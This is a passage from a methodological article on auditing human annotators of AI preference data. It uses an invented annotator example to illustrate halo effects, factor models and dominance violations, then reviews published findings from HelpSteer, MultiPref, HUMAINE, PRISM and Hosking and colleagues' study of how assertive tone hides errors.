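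| Correctness ratings from | Clarity ratings from | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya, same sitting | 0.60 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maya | Maya, other sitting | 0.47 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Maya or Ines | The other annotator | 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.55 |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.63 suggests that passing moods or impressions raised Maya's scores together. The further fall to 0.55 may reflect opinions that she holds consistently and Ines doesn't share, though with 50 repeated answers this difference could easily be chance. Averaging the two women's scores before correlating them would have hidden these differences, because the averages correlate at about 0.57.

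Even 0.55 may be too high, because comparing annotators won't remove an error they share, such as overrating tidy answers. Tom would be a poor partner for this comparison because he usually repeats his correctness score as his clarity score, which would correlate with Maya's correctness ratings for that reason alone.

In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) applied this kind of reasoning to 90 years of workplace studies. They estimated that halo inflated the correlations between one rater's scores by 33% for supervisors and 63% for colleagues. A 33% inflation would raise a correlation of 0.45 to 0.60.

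### Step 4: Fit a one-factor model

A one-factor model assumes that the components correlate only because they all reflect one underlying quantity. Each component has a loading, which is its correlation with that quantity, and the model predicts that two components correlate at the product of their loadings. With three components, the loadings can be worked out by hand. For correctness,

loading² = (0.60 × 0.53) / 0.56 = 0.57, so the loading is about 0.75

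The loadings for clarity and completeness are about 0.80 and 0.70. On average, the factor accounts for 57% of the variation in Maya's component ratings.

The model reproduces Maya's correlations exactly, but this is not evidence that the model is right, because three loadings can almost always be chosen to fit three correlations. A form needs at least four components before its data can be used to test the model.

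The factor could reflect the real quality of the answers rather than halo. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance after they controlled for halo and three other sources of error. Shared error can also produce a strong factor. In a simulation by Saccenti and colleagues, adding shared error made all the variables contribute about equally to the main pattern, when only some had contributed before. Rerunning the model on correlations between different annotators helps separate these explanations, because a factor that comes from one person's private impressions should shrink.

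### Residual halo and the choice of raters

When several people rate the same answers, a many-facet Rasch model, the kind Kim used for essay scores, offers another way to look for halo. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives the formula for a five-point scale:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives, for example, a 4 instead of a 3. Better answers raise the odds, while stricter raters (severity) and harder components (difficulty) lower them. The threshold allows some steps on the scale, such as the step from 4 to 5, to be harder than others.

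The fitted model predicts Maya's rating of each answer on each component. A residual is her actual rating minus the prediction. If she rates an answer higher than predicted on correctness, clarity and completeness, something has raised all three ratings. Residual halo is the average correlation between her residuals on different components.

This is more informative than the raw correlation because the model has already removed estimated quality and her general strictness. But the estimate of quality comes from the ratings themselves, including Maya's, so residual halo depends on who else is in the model. Suppose she likes one answer so much that she adds 1.2 points to every component, and the other annotators don't share her opinion. Using simple averages in place of the full model gives these results:

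| Raters in the model | Rise in the estimated quality of the answer | Maya's residual on each component |
|---|---|---|
| Maya alone | 1.2 | 0 |
| Maya and one other | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maya and five others | 0.2 | 1.0 |

When Maya is the only rater, the model treats her enthusiasm as quality and no halo effect is visible. The same happens in a larger group if everyone shares her enthusiasm.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, reports how large this effect can be. Two trained people had scored each school essay on several traits. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only them, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included 11 AI graders, even though the human scores were the same. A likely reason is that each person supplied half of the evidence about an essay's quality in the first model but only a thirteenth in the second. Sunkavalli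 concludes that residual halo can't be compared between studies that use different raters or different rating forms. A developer who wants to know whether Maya shows more halo than Ines should include both in the same model, using their ratings of the same answers.

Residual halo can also come from a simplification in the model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual versions treat a rater's severity as constant across everything they rate. If Maya is stricter with legal answers, her residuals on those answers will be lower on every component, which looks like halo. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model to remove it. For Maya, that means plotting her residuals by topic before drawing any conclusion about halo.

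### Step 5: Predict the overall judgment from the components

Maya's correlations imply the following weights when every rating has the same standard deviation:

predicted O = 0.21 × correctness + 0.49 × clarity + 0.21 × completeness

The equation explains 61% of the variation in her overall scores. Each weight has a standard error of about 0.06, so clarity clearly has a larger weight than correctness. The larger weight doesn't establish that Maya cares more about clarity, because halo can distort the weights.

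A rule with enough terms can fit the peculiarities of any dataset, so the equation also needs a test on answers that weren't used to fit it. An auditor can fit it on 75 of the prompts and predict the overall scores for the other 25. Both answers to a prompt should go in the same group, because separating them would make the test easier. Here the share of variation explained drops only slightly, to 58%. The test is worth repeating with terms that let one component change the effect of another, in case Maya applies a veto. These terms should be left out if they improve the fit only on the original 75 prompts.

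The part that the components don't explain can seem larger or smaller depending on the unit. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) tests how closely AI judges' verdicts follow their own component scores, and reports √(1 − R²). For Maya, the same result could be reported as "39% unexplained" or as √0.39, which is about 0.62.

A weight close to zero may only mean that a problem was rare, as with safety in a batch of safe answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) related overall scores to ten types of error. The four types with no weight, including harmfulness, were also the rarest, and each occurred in less than 1% of outputs.

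Comparing two annotators' equations can show whether they choose differently because they weight the components differently, which Cao and colleagues call a difference in prioritisation. The comparison doesn't help with a difference in perception, such as when Maya and Ines disagree about which answer is correct and somebody needs to check the facts.

### Step 6: Count dominance violations

A dominance violation was possible in 40 of Maya's 100 pairs, and she committed 6. Whether 6 is a lot depends on how many a sensible but imperfect person would commit in the same 40 pairs.

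Researchers who use choice surveys face the same question. Their standard theory, random utility theory, models a choice as depending on how much a person values each option, plus some random error. People will therefore sometimes choose an option they value less, especially when the options are close in value. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that people can also answer a repeated question differently without violating the theory.

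Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, calculated how many people should fail a dominance test if the theory is right. They used a logistic model, which for two options has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Of the 14 choice sets they analysed, seven had significantly fewer failures than expected, five had about the expected number and two had more.

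For Maya, the first step is to fit a logistic model to the 55 pairs in which each answer scores higher on at least one component. Leaving out the 40 dominance pairs keeps their violations from raising the expected number of violations. The remaining 5 pairs have identical component scores. The fitted weights then determine how far ahead the better-scored answer is in each dominance pair. If its lead is d, the probability that Maya chooses the other answer is 1 / (1 + e^d).

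| Weighted lead | Pairs | Chance of a violation in each | Expected violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27% | 5.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3% | 0.2 | 3 |
| All | 40 | | 7.0 | 6 |

Maya's total of 6 violations is close to the model's prediction of 7 (standard deviation about 2.3). But three of them occurred in the 8 pairs with a large lead, where the model predicts almost none and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 800. An audit that reported only the total would have missed the pairs that most need explaining.

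This calculation treats the component scores as fixed, although they contain errors too. A simulation can include those errors. It starts with the fitted rule, adds random error to the component scores and choices in the amounts that the repeated ratings suggest, and counts the violations. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of violation counts that random error alone would produce.

A poorly fitted model makes almost any number of violations look acceptable. In one study that Tervonen and colleagues examined, the estimated weights were so uncertain that the model predicted 49% of people would choose the worse option. Maya's weights are also uncertain because they are estimated from only 55 pairs, so the audit should recalculate the expected number of violations across the plausible range of weights.

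Raw counts can also exaggerate the problem. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) tested whether people choose the better option at least as often when it is better in every respect as when the options involve a trade-off. In choices between options with several attributes, 15.6% of comparisons showed the opposite, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In choices between lotteries, 7.7% of comparisons showed the opposite, and some of these differences were significant.

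### Step 7: Read the conflicting cases

Calculation can't show whether an inconsistent rating was a misclick or had a good reason that the form didn't ask about. In a survey on health spending, *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* found that 8 of 274 people chose an option that was worse than the alternative. One of them chose the more expensive option and gave the reason "costs less". Most of the eight explained their reasoning in detail, and the paper interprets their choices as careless rather than irrational.

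Other apparent violations make sense once the reader knows what the person assumed. Tervonen and colleagues give the example of patients who take a higher price as a sign of better care. They may choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical treatments, which looks irrational only if the reader assumes that a higher price is purely a disadvantage.

In the invented data, Maya's three large violations have two causes. In one pair, her comment praises the answer she rejected, so she probably clicked the wrong button. In each of the other two, she rejected the higher-scoring answer, which opens by telling the user the question is silly. Her choice was reasonable, but the form has no component for tone.

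Two cases are not enough to show that tone matters in general. The person reading the conflicts should also read a random sample of ordinary pairs, without knowing which are which, and mark condescending answers in both groups. If condescension is just as common in the ordinary pairs and Maya often chooses the condescending answer there, condescension is a poor explanation for the conflicts.

Researchers have not agreed on how many failures justify removing an annotator. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* makes this point about health surveys, where researchers use several such tests. Tervonen and colleagues reviewed 28 studies with a dominance test, and 46% of these excluded participants because of it. Ten studies checked whether exclusion changed their results, and none found a material difference. Exclusion can bias a sample, for instance by removing people who find numbers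 difficult. Correcting Maya's wrong click is easy to justify if she confirms the mistake, but deleting her choices about the condescending answers would discard the only evidence about tone.

### What the results suggest together

| Results | Likely explanations | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Components correlate strongly within one annotator and much less between annotators | Private halo, or annotators who understand the components differently | Ask annotators to explain each component, then change one quality of an answer and see whether their ratings of the others move |
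| Components correlate strongly both within and between annotators | Qualities that really go together, or a feature that everyone overrates | Compare the correctness ratings with an independent fact-check |
| Components correlate weakly and most scores are at the top of the scale | A ceiling effect that could hide halo | Add weaker answers |
| The components predict the verdict poorly, but the annotator repeats the same verdicts | A missing component or a veto | Read the worst-predicted cases, then add the suspected component or a veto term and test on new prompts |
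| The components predict the verdict poorly, and the verdicts change on repetition | Random error, or no settled opinion | Repeat a sample with clearer instructions and more time |
| Violations are about as common as expected and mostly involve small leads | Ordinary random error | Show the same pairs again |
| Violations are more common than expected where the lead is large | Slips, or a missing component | Ask the annotator about those pairs |

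Maya's results fit the first and last rows. The gap between her corrected correlation of 0.80 and the 0.55 found across annotators suggests some private halo. The two condescending answers suggest that the form should include a question about tone. Looking only at answers with the same overall rating would not confirm the halo, since real differences in quality could produce the same pattern.

The large weight on clarity is harder to interpret because Maya may value clear writing more than correct facts, or she may miss mistakes in clear answers. To find out which, the developer could add a factual error to some clear answers and ask her to rate them. If her correctness score stays high, she is missing the error. If it falls but she still prefers the answer, she cares more about clarity.

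## What published preference datasets show

Few public preference datasets could support an audit like Maya's. Many record only which answer was preferred, and those with component scores often lack annotator identities or repeated ratings. UltraFeedback has scores on several criteria, but a language model supplied them. The datasets in which people gave both overall and component judgments each allow only part of the audit.

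### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series has the most detailed published figures. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,120 answers that about 200 annotators in the United States scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness served as the overall judgment. A single NVIDIA model wrote four answers to each prompt, and one annotator scored each answer without comparing it with the others.

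*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the next release, changed most of this. It used about 1,000 annotators and 21,362 answers, two to a prompt. Each annotator scored the two answers one after the other. At least three people rated every answer, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most. Across all its checks, it discarded about half of the annotations. The guidelines list helpfulness first and call it the "overall quality rating", so an annotator who worked down the list would have given the overall rating first. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, that order seemed to hide the restaurant's weak point.

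The table compares the two releases. The last two columns show how much higher helpfulness was, on average, for each extra point on a component. Each value is the published correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of helpfulness (0.98 in 2023, 1.27 in 2024) and divided by the component's standard deviation.

| Component | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | 2024 | Standard deviation, 2023 | 2024 | Extra helpfulness per point, 2023 | 2024 |
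|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more in HelpSteer2 because stronger models had made nearly all the answers coherent. They also conclude that complexity and length had less influence on annotators than before.

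### Why the correlations changed

Coherence correlated less strongly with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in the 2023 data. The team attributes the drop to the narrow spread of coherence scores, which averaged 3.64 out of 4. This explanation fits the fact that each extra point of coherence went with a larger increase in helpfulness than in 2023. Complexity shows the same pattern, which counts against the claim that annotators had become less influenced by it. These figures don't measure how much weight annotators gave each attribute, though, because an incoherent answer is often wrong as well.

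Correctness varied more in HelpSteer2, probably because the answers came from models of very different sizes and from some human writers. In the 2023 data, an extra point of correctness went with 0.84 points of helpfulness, and the part of helpfulness that correctness didn't predict had a standard deviation of 0.51. If both figures had stayed the same while the spread of correctness widened to 1.27, the correlation would have been

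0.84 × 1.27 / √((0.84 × 1.27)² + 0.51²) = 0.90

So the wider range could account for a little over half of the rise from 0.85 to 0.94. Averaging could easily account for the rest. Averaging three independent ratings removes two-thirds of any purely random variance, and the variance that correctness didn't predict fell by only about a third between the releases. Annotators may also have come to care more about accuracy, but the rise could be explained without that.

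New guidelines probably played a smaller part, since the team took most of them from HelpSteer. The team did clarify edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Both steps would push annotators towards a shared reading of "helpful", and the definitions make correctness a likely basis for it. An answer gets full marks for correctness only if it completes the task and leaves out no necessary detail, which is also most of what makes an answer helpful.

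The team's reading looks right only for verbosity, where the extra helpfulness per point fell by almost two-thirds. But the answers had also become three times as long on average, so extra length was less likely to supply something missing. A weak correlation could also mean that annotators disliked both very short and very long answers, in which case length would still matter a good deal.

Halo is harder to assess. After filtering, two annotators' helpfulness scores agreed at 0.79 on weighted kappa, and so did their correctness scores. Kappa is close to a reliability here, which gives the average of three ratings a reliability of

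3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

The attenuation formula then limits the correlation between the two averages to 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, unless the ratings shared errors. The published correlation is 0.94, so they probably did share some. But shared errors need not come from a halo effect. An annotator who overlooks a mistake will overrate the answer's correctness and, reasonably, its helpfulness too. In that case the error passes from the component rating to the overall rating, which is not halo.

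The correlation between correctness and coherence would be more informative, because neither rating should depend on the other. *HelpSteer* doesn't give it, but the published figures narrow it down. The four components together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone explains 0.8525², or 72.7%. Coherence therefore adds at most about 0.3 percentage points, despite its correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. The amount it adds to correctness is

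(0.63 − 0.85 × r)² / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between correctness and coherence. The result is that small only if r lies between about 0.70 and 0.79. The two sets of ratings overlapped heavily, and anyone predicting helpfulness could have ignored coherence. With one annotator per answer, nobody can tell whether the overlap came from the answers or from the person rating them.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

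*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added a direct choice between two answers to the HelpSteer2 ratings. After scoring both answers, annotators said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, and they wrote a reason for their choice. Three to five people judged each pair. The averaged choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores, and in 93.4% of the strongest preferences, those scores differed by 3 or 4 points.

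Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a choice can separate answers that share a score on a five-point scale. That is plausible, but for each pair they averaged only the three choices that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number, which would produce many consistent preferences by chance.

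If every annotator tossed a coin between "slightly better" for one answer and "slightly better" for the other, about 40% of HelpSteer2 pairs would show a consistent preference, not far below 45.5%. With three annotators, all three would agree 25% of the time, and otherwise the average would round to zero. At least three would agree 62.5% of the time with four annotators, and always with five. The 40% estimate assumes that about a fifth of answers had five annotators and the rest had three, which matches HelpSteer2's average of 3.41. The comparison is rough because real annotators also used the stronger options, and the unfiltered choices would give a better test. *Diverging Preferences* compared each annotator's overall scores for the two answers and found that annotators' preferences clearly conflicted in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

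The guidelines, like those for HelpSteer3-Preference, also allowed preferences that the component scores don't explain. For example, they ranked formatting above clarity, but the rating form had no score for formatting.

A language model sorted the written reasons by topic. Correctness came up in 61.4% of them, coherence in 30.3% and length in 23.6%. Annotators mentioned length often even though its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.06, which fits the suggestion that they marked answers down for being too long as well as too short. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. Given Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, though, annotators' failure to mention style is weak evidence that it had no effect.

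The later HelpSteer3 releases concentrate on choices and written feedback. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues analyse the choices and their justifications, but do not report how the choices relate to the component scores that the guidelines told annotators to assign first. Anyone who calculates this relation should analyse the two labelling companies' data separately. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, mostly expressed clear preferences, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave many more hedged ones. This difference could come from the companies' training or from easier multilingual prompts, but in pooled data it could look like a difference in how people weigh the components.

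### How often choices contradict component judgments

MultiPref and HUMAINE contain both component and overall comparisons, so they can be used to count dominance violations directly. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) judged each pair. The annotators, drawn from a pool of 227, each compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, gave an overall preference, and said whether that preference was clear or slight.

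The HUMAINE dataset comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom chat with two models at once on a topic of their choice. They then picked a winner, or declared a tie, overall and on each of four components: task performance and reasoning, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and safety.

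In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked both datasets for cases in which a person's component judgments favoured one answer on at least one point and never favoured the other. For MultiPref, they used judgments from 80 people who had each compared many pairs.

| | MultiPref | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments examined | 4,847 | 30,425 |
| Components favoured one answer and never the other | 3,369 | 23,732 |
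| Person chose that answer overall | 3,246 | 22,241 |
| Person declared an overall tie | 100 | 1,295 |
| Person chose the other answer overall | 23 | 196 |

Excluding ties, people's overall judgments contradicted their component judgments in 0.7% of these cases in MultiPref and 0.9% in HUMAINE. Misclicks could account for many of these contradictions. Both forms allow ties, which probably lowers the count because people who see little difference don't have to state a preference.

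A low rate of dominance violations doesn't show that the component judgments are good. An annotator who decided that response A was better and then marked it as more helpful, more truthful and more harmless without checking would never produce one. Some annotators may also have avoided violations because they wanted to look consistent.

Contradictions are rare only when both judgments come from the same person. Pan and colleagues replaced each person's component judgments in MultiPref with the average of the other three people's, while keeping the person's own overall choice. In 2,707 cases where both the original and the averaged component judgments favoured an answer, contradictions rose from 16 (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). Using one other person's judgments instead of the average gave a rate of 29.9% in a slightly smaller set of cases. Ordinary disagreement about which answer is better would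 produce a large rise even if nobody showed any halo, so the rise doesn't measure halo. But a developer who takes component judgments from one group of annotators and overall choices from another will find dozens of times more apparent contradictions than individual annotators produce.

### How people settle trade-offs

To learn how people weigh components, a developer needs cases in which the components conflict, and MultiPref has few. In 3,269 of the 3,515 overall choices that weren't ties, the person's component judgments all pointed the same way or were tied, leaving only 246 in which they conflicted. A regression on such data may predict the overall choices very well but reveal little about the weights, because almost any positive weights would predict the same winners.

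Pan and colleagues tested whether a person's early trade-offs predict later ones. For each of the 80 people, they took up to four early pairs in which the components conflicted and found every set of positive weights that fitted the choices. They then predicted the person's later choices wherever all of those sets favoured the same answer. The method added 106 predictions for pairs where the person picked a winner, and 16 of them (15%) were wrong. For two people, no set of positive weights fitted even the early choices.

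An error rate of 15% is much higher than the 0.7% for dominance cases, but conflicts between components are also harder to judge. People may have changed their priorities, used a veto, or been nearly indifferent. Each person had about two early conflicts on average, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

HUMAINE has more conflicts. In 756 comparisons, three components favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other. Of the 723 people who then chose an overall winner, 28 (3.9%) chose the answer favoured by only one component. Split by component, the published totals show that people chose the answer favoured only on trust and safety in 14 of 225 cases (6.2%), and the answer favoured only on one of the other components in 14 of 498 (2.8%). The difference could be due to chance. Few people treated safety as a veto, but in everyday chats about sport or cooking, the "safer"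 answer may have been only marginally safer.

### Which components people can tell apart

HUMAINE participants declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons but an overall tie in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they chose an overall winner but declared a tie on trust and safety, which means they did not simply copy their overall verdict into every component. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open-ended chats seldom give people a reason to judge safety, or that the models may have become equally safe.

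The models' rankings also differed by component. The model grok-3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style, and magistral-medium came second for interaction fluidity but twelfth for trust and safety. If the component judgments had recorded only general liking, the rankings would have differed only by chance. Many of the models had similar scores, so chance could explain some of the differences, but the component judgments probably contain some information beyond general liking.

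The project's pilot study suggests the opposite. In it, 514 people in the United States rated their chats on 30 items. Petrova and colleagues tried to fit a model with five separate factors, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the maximum of 1. They couldn't distinguish the two factors in the data, so they merged them. The eight items in the final task performance and reasoning component had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely items vary together) of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80 between the items.

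The team concluded that participants don't make fine distinctions between many aspects of an answer. A halo effect would explain that, but so would straightlining (giving every item the same score) on a long form, or models that reason well and therefore also complete tasks well. The main study asked participants to pick a winner on each of four components, which may have helped them discriminate better than scoring 30 items did in the pilot, but the pilot also used different tasks and models.

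### PRISM and the use of the scale

PRISM records who gave each rating, so researchers can also check how differently people use its scale of 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and converted its scores into predicted ratings for 1,394 participants. The typical error was 25.5 points when Raj used one formula for everybody. It fell to 23.3 points when each person had a separate formula, pulled towards the group average if that person had given few ratings.

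Some people start higher on the scale or spread their scores more widely, so one person's 70 may indicate less approval than another's 60. Demographic information was a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender was reliably related to the formulas, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline scores.

Still, the improvement was small compared with the error that remained. Ghafouri and colleagues report that identical content in PRISM received ratings across the full scale, and Raj's result suggests that people's habits in using the scale explain only part of that spread. The reward model caused some of the remaining error, since it picked the preferred answer in only 64% of new pairs.

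### Other ways of dividing the judgment

In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a helpful but dangerous answer doesn't get one ambiguous label. But if one answer ranks higher on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, the two rankings alone don't show which the annotator would choose. The developer therefore can't infer an aggregation rule from them and has to supply one.

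Early work on human feedback already included ratings on separate axes. Wang and colleagues credit a 2020 summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues with identifying accuracy, coverage and coherence as parts of a summary's overall quality. OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions with the help of web pages, also collected ratings by axis. For long-form question answering, Wu and colleagues stressed relevance, factuality and completeness in 2023. Coverage in a summary is similar to completeness in an answer, but HelpSteer2's definition of correctness includes completeness. A correlation between correctness and overall quality may therefore measure different things in different datasets.

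The meaning of the overall question can also vary between datasets. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on seven components, such as clarity and tone, and then gave an overall preference. They were told to choose the answer that better suited a described user, not to judge correctness, so an annotator could sensibly prefer code that didn't work. The dataset has only 72 tasks, but merging its overall judgments with those from HelpSteer2 would combine answers to two different questions.

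### Which measures researchers have published

A dash in the table means that none of the studies discussed here reports the measure. MultiPref offers the best chance of filling these gaps because it keeps four people's component judgments for each pair. A researcher could use them to compare correlations within and between annotators, as in the audit of Maya and Ines.

| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference | MultiPref | HUMAINE | PRISM |
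|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation of overall rating to each component | Correlations of 0.24 to 0.85 | Correlations of 0.06 to 0.94 | – | – | – | With text measures only |
| Relation of overall choice to overall rating | – | Correlation of 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| Correlations between components | – | – | – | – | Pilot study only | Averages per person only |
| Share of overall rating explained by components | 73.0% | – | – | – | – | – |
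| Agreement between raters on components | Not possible, one rater per answer | Kappa of 0.43 to 0.79 | – | – | – | Not possible, one rater per conversation |
| Repeated ratings by the same person | – | – | – | – | – | Some identical exchanges, overall score only |
| Dominance violations by one person | – | – | – | 0.7% | 0.9% | – |
| Prediction of a person's later trade-offs | – | – | – | 85% correct | – | – |
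| Residual halo | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Component ratings compared with an independent fact-check | – | – | – | – | – | – |

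## Testing annotators with mismatched answers and altered tone

None of these datasets lets a developer compare annotators' component ratings with an independent check of the answers. Researchers can still separate rater error from real correlation between features by running an experiment like Nisbett and Wilson's, in which they alter one feature of an answer and check whether ratings of an unaltered feature change. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo ran experiments of this kind on AI answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

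### Which errors lower the overall score

The team started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were existing human-written texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, no one's error marks could influence their own overall score in this comparison.

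*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Each weight is the expected fall in the overall score when that type of error is present.

| Error | Fall in overall score | Average share of outputs marked |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a reasonable request | 0.95 or more | 1.9% |
| Ignores formatting or length requirements | 0.76 | 2.6% |
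| Goes off topic | 0.60 | 5.2% |
| Gets a fact wrong | 0.35 | 6.0% |
| Misrepresents the request | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 0 | 1.6% |

Repetition also lowered scores. Harmfulness, poor grammar and acting outside a chatbot's limits had no weight, but they were rare.

The zero for self-contradiction is less informative than it looks. The team used Lasso regression, which shrinks every weight towards zero and shrinks the weights of rare errors most. With the usual form of the penalty, and errors that are unrelated to each other, the shrinkage is about

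α / (p × (1 − p))

where α is the strength of the penalty (0.01 here) and p is the share of outputs with the error. That takes about 0.18 points off the weight for factual errors and 0.65 off the weight for self-contradiction. A self-contradiction could therefore cost an answer more than half a point and still get a weight of zero. Refusals were rarer than factual errors and so lost more to shrinkage, which means that the large gap between those two is real.

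People may mind factual errors even though these errors have a low weight. Nobody asked the overall raters to check facts, and a mistake that a rater misses can't lower the score. Unreliable error marks also pull a weight towards zero, and the people marking errors agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than about refusals (0.94), even though they were told to use Wikipedia or Google.

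The annotators who marked errors also gave an overall score after finishing the checklist. Their overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's scores did. The paper attributes this to priming, and Schneider and colleagues' restaurant experiments make that plausible. But the correlations would probably have been higher even without priming, because mistakes that one person makes in both judgments raise the correlation between them.

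### Answers to a different request

As an attention check, the team sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a user who asked about leap years might get instructions for making gin. The instructions would be useless to that user, but the guidelines specified that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality and self-contradiction.

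The crowdworkers noticed the mismatch and rated the misplaced answer lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. They rightly marked more misplaced answers as irrelevant and as misrepresenting the request, and did not mark more of them for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on what the user asked.

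This is good evidence of rater error, because a real link between relevance and accuracy can't explain it. The researchers suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then expected to find mistakes. If so, the impression affected only some of the components. Annotators may have relied on it for those that are hardest to check, such as factual accuracy, and not for obvious ones, such as whether an answer is a refusal.

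Poor discrimination could also explain part of the result. Despite the guidelines, some annotators may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". A developer could test this by pairing questions with unrelated answers that are obviously true, such as a sentence giving the capital of France. An annotator who marks such an answer as false has probably confused truth with relevance.

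The matched and mismatched answers were different texts, so the comparison assumes that the model made mistakes at about the same rate in both. Showing annotators the same text with two different requests would avoid this assumption.

### Confident mistakes

The team's second study used 1,500 outputs from five models. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language, and some outputs had no such instruction. Separate groups again marked errors and gave overall scores, while a third group rated assertiveness and complexity. An instruction to sound confident might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. These are the results after they removed refusals:

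| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks to choose the most accurate of these three versions would have picked the least accurate one.

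The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. That difference could easily be chance, so it is uncertain whether the assertive answers were less accurate. There is stronger evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive answers. The gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, and by a rough calculation the difference between those gaps is a little over two standard errors.

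Complex language had no such effect on factual errors. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, and the researchers also found slightly fewer in the complex ones (18.6% compared with 25.0%). But both assertive and complex answers seemed less repetitive to crowdworkers than they were.

The study's biggest weakness is that its designers also supplied the true answers. They knew what they expected to find and could see each answer's tone as they checked it. Hosking (2024) explains in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that the team checked carefully because "we had a vested interest in the study", but that interest is also a reason to bring in outside checkers. The hidden instructions also changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, and perhaps their mistakes were easier to spot.

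The effect of tone on overall judgments is also unclear. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this may be because better answers sound more confident. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one.

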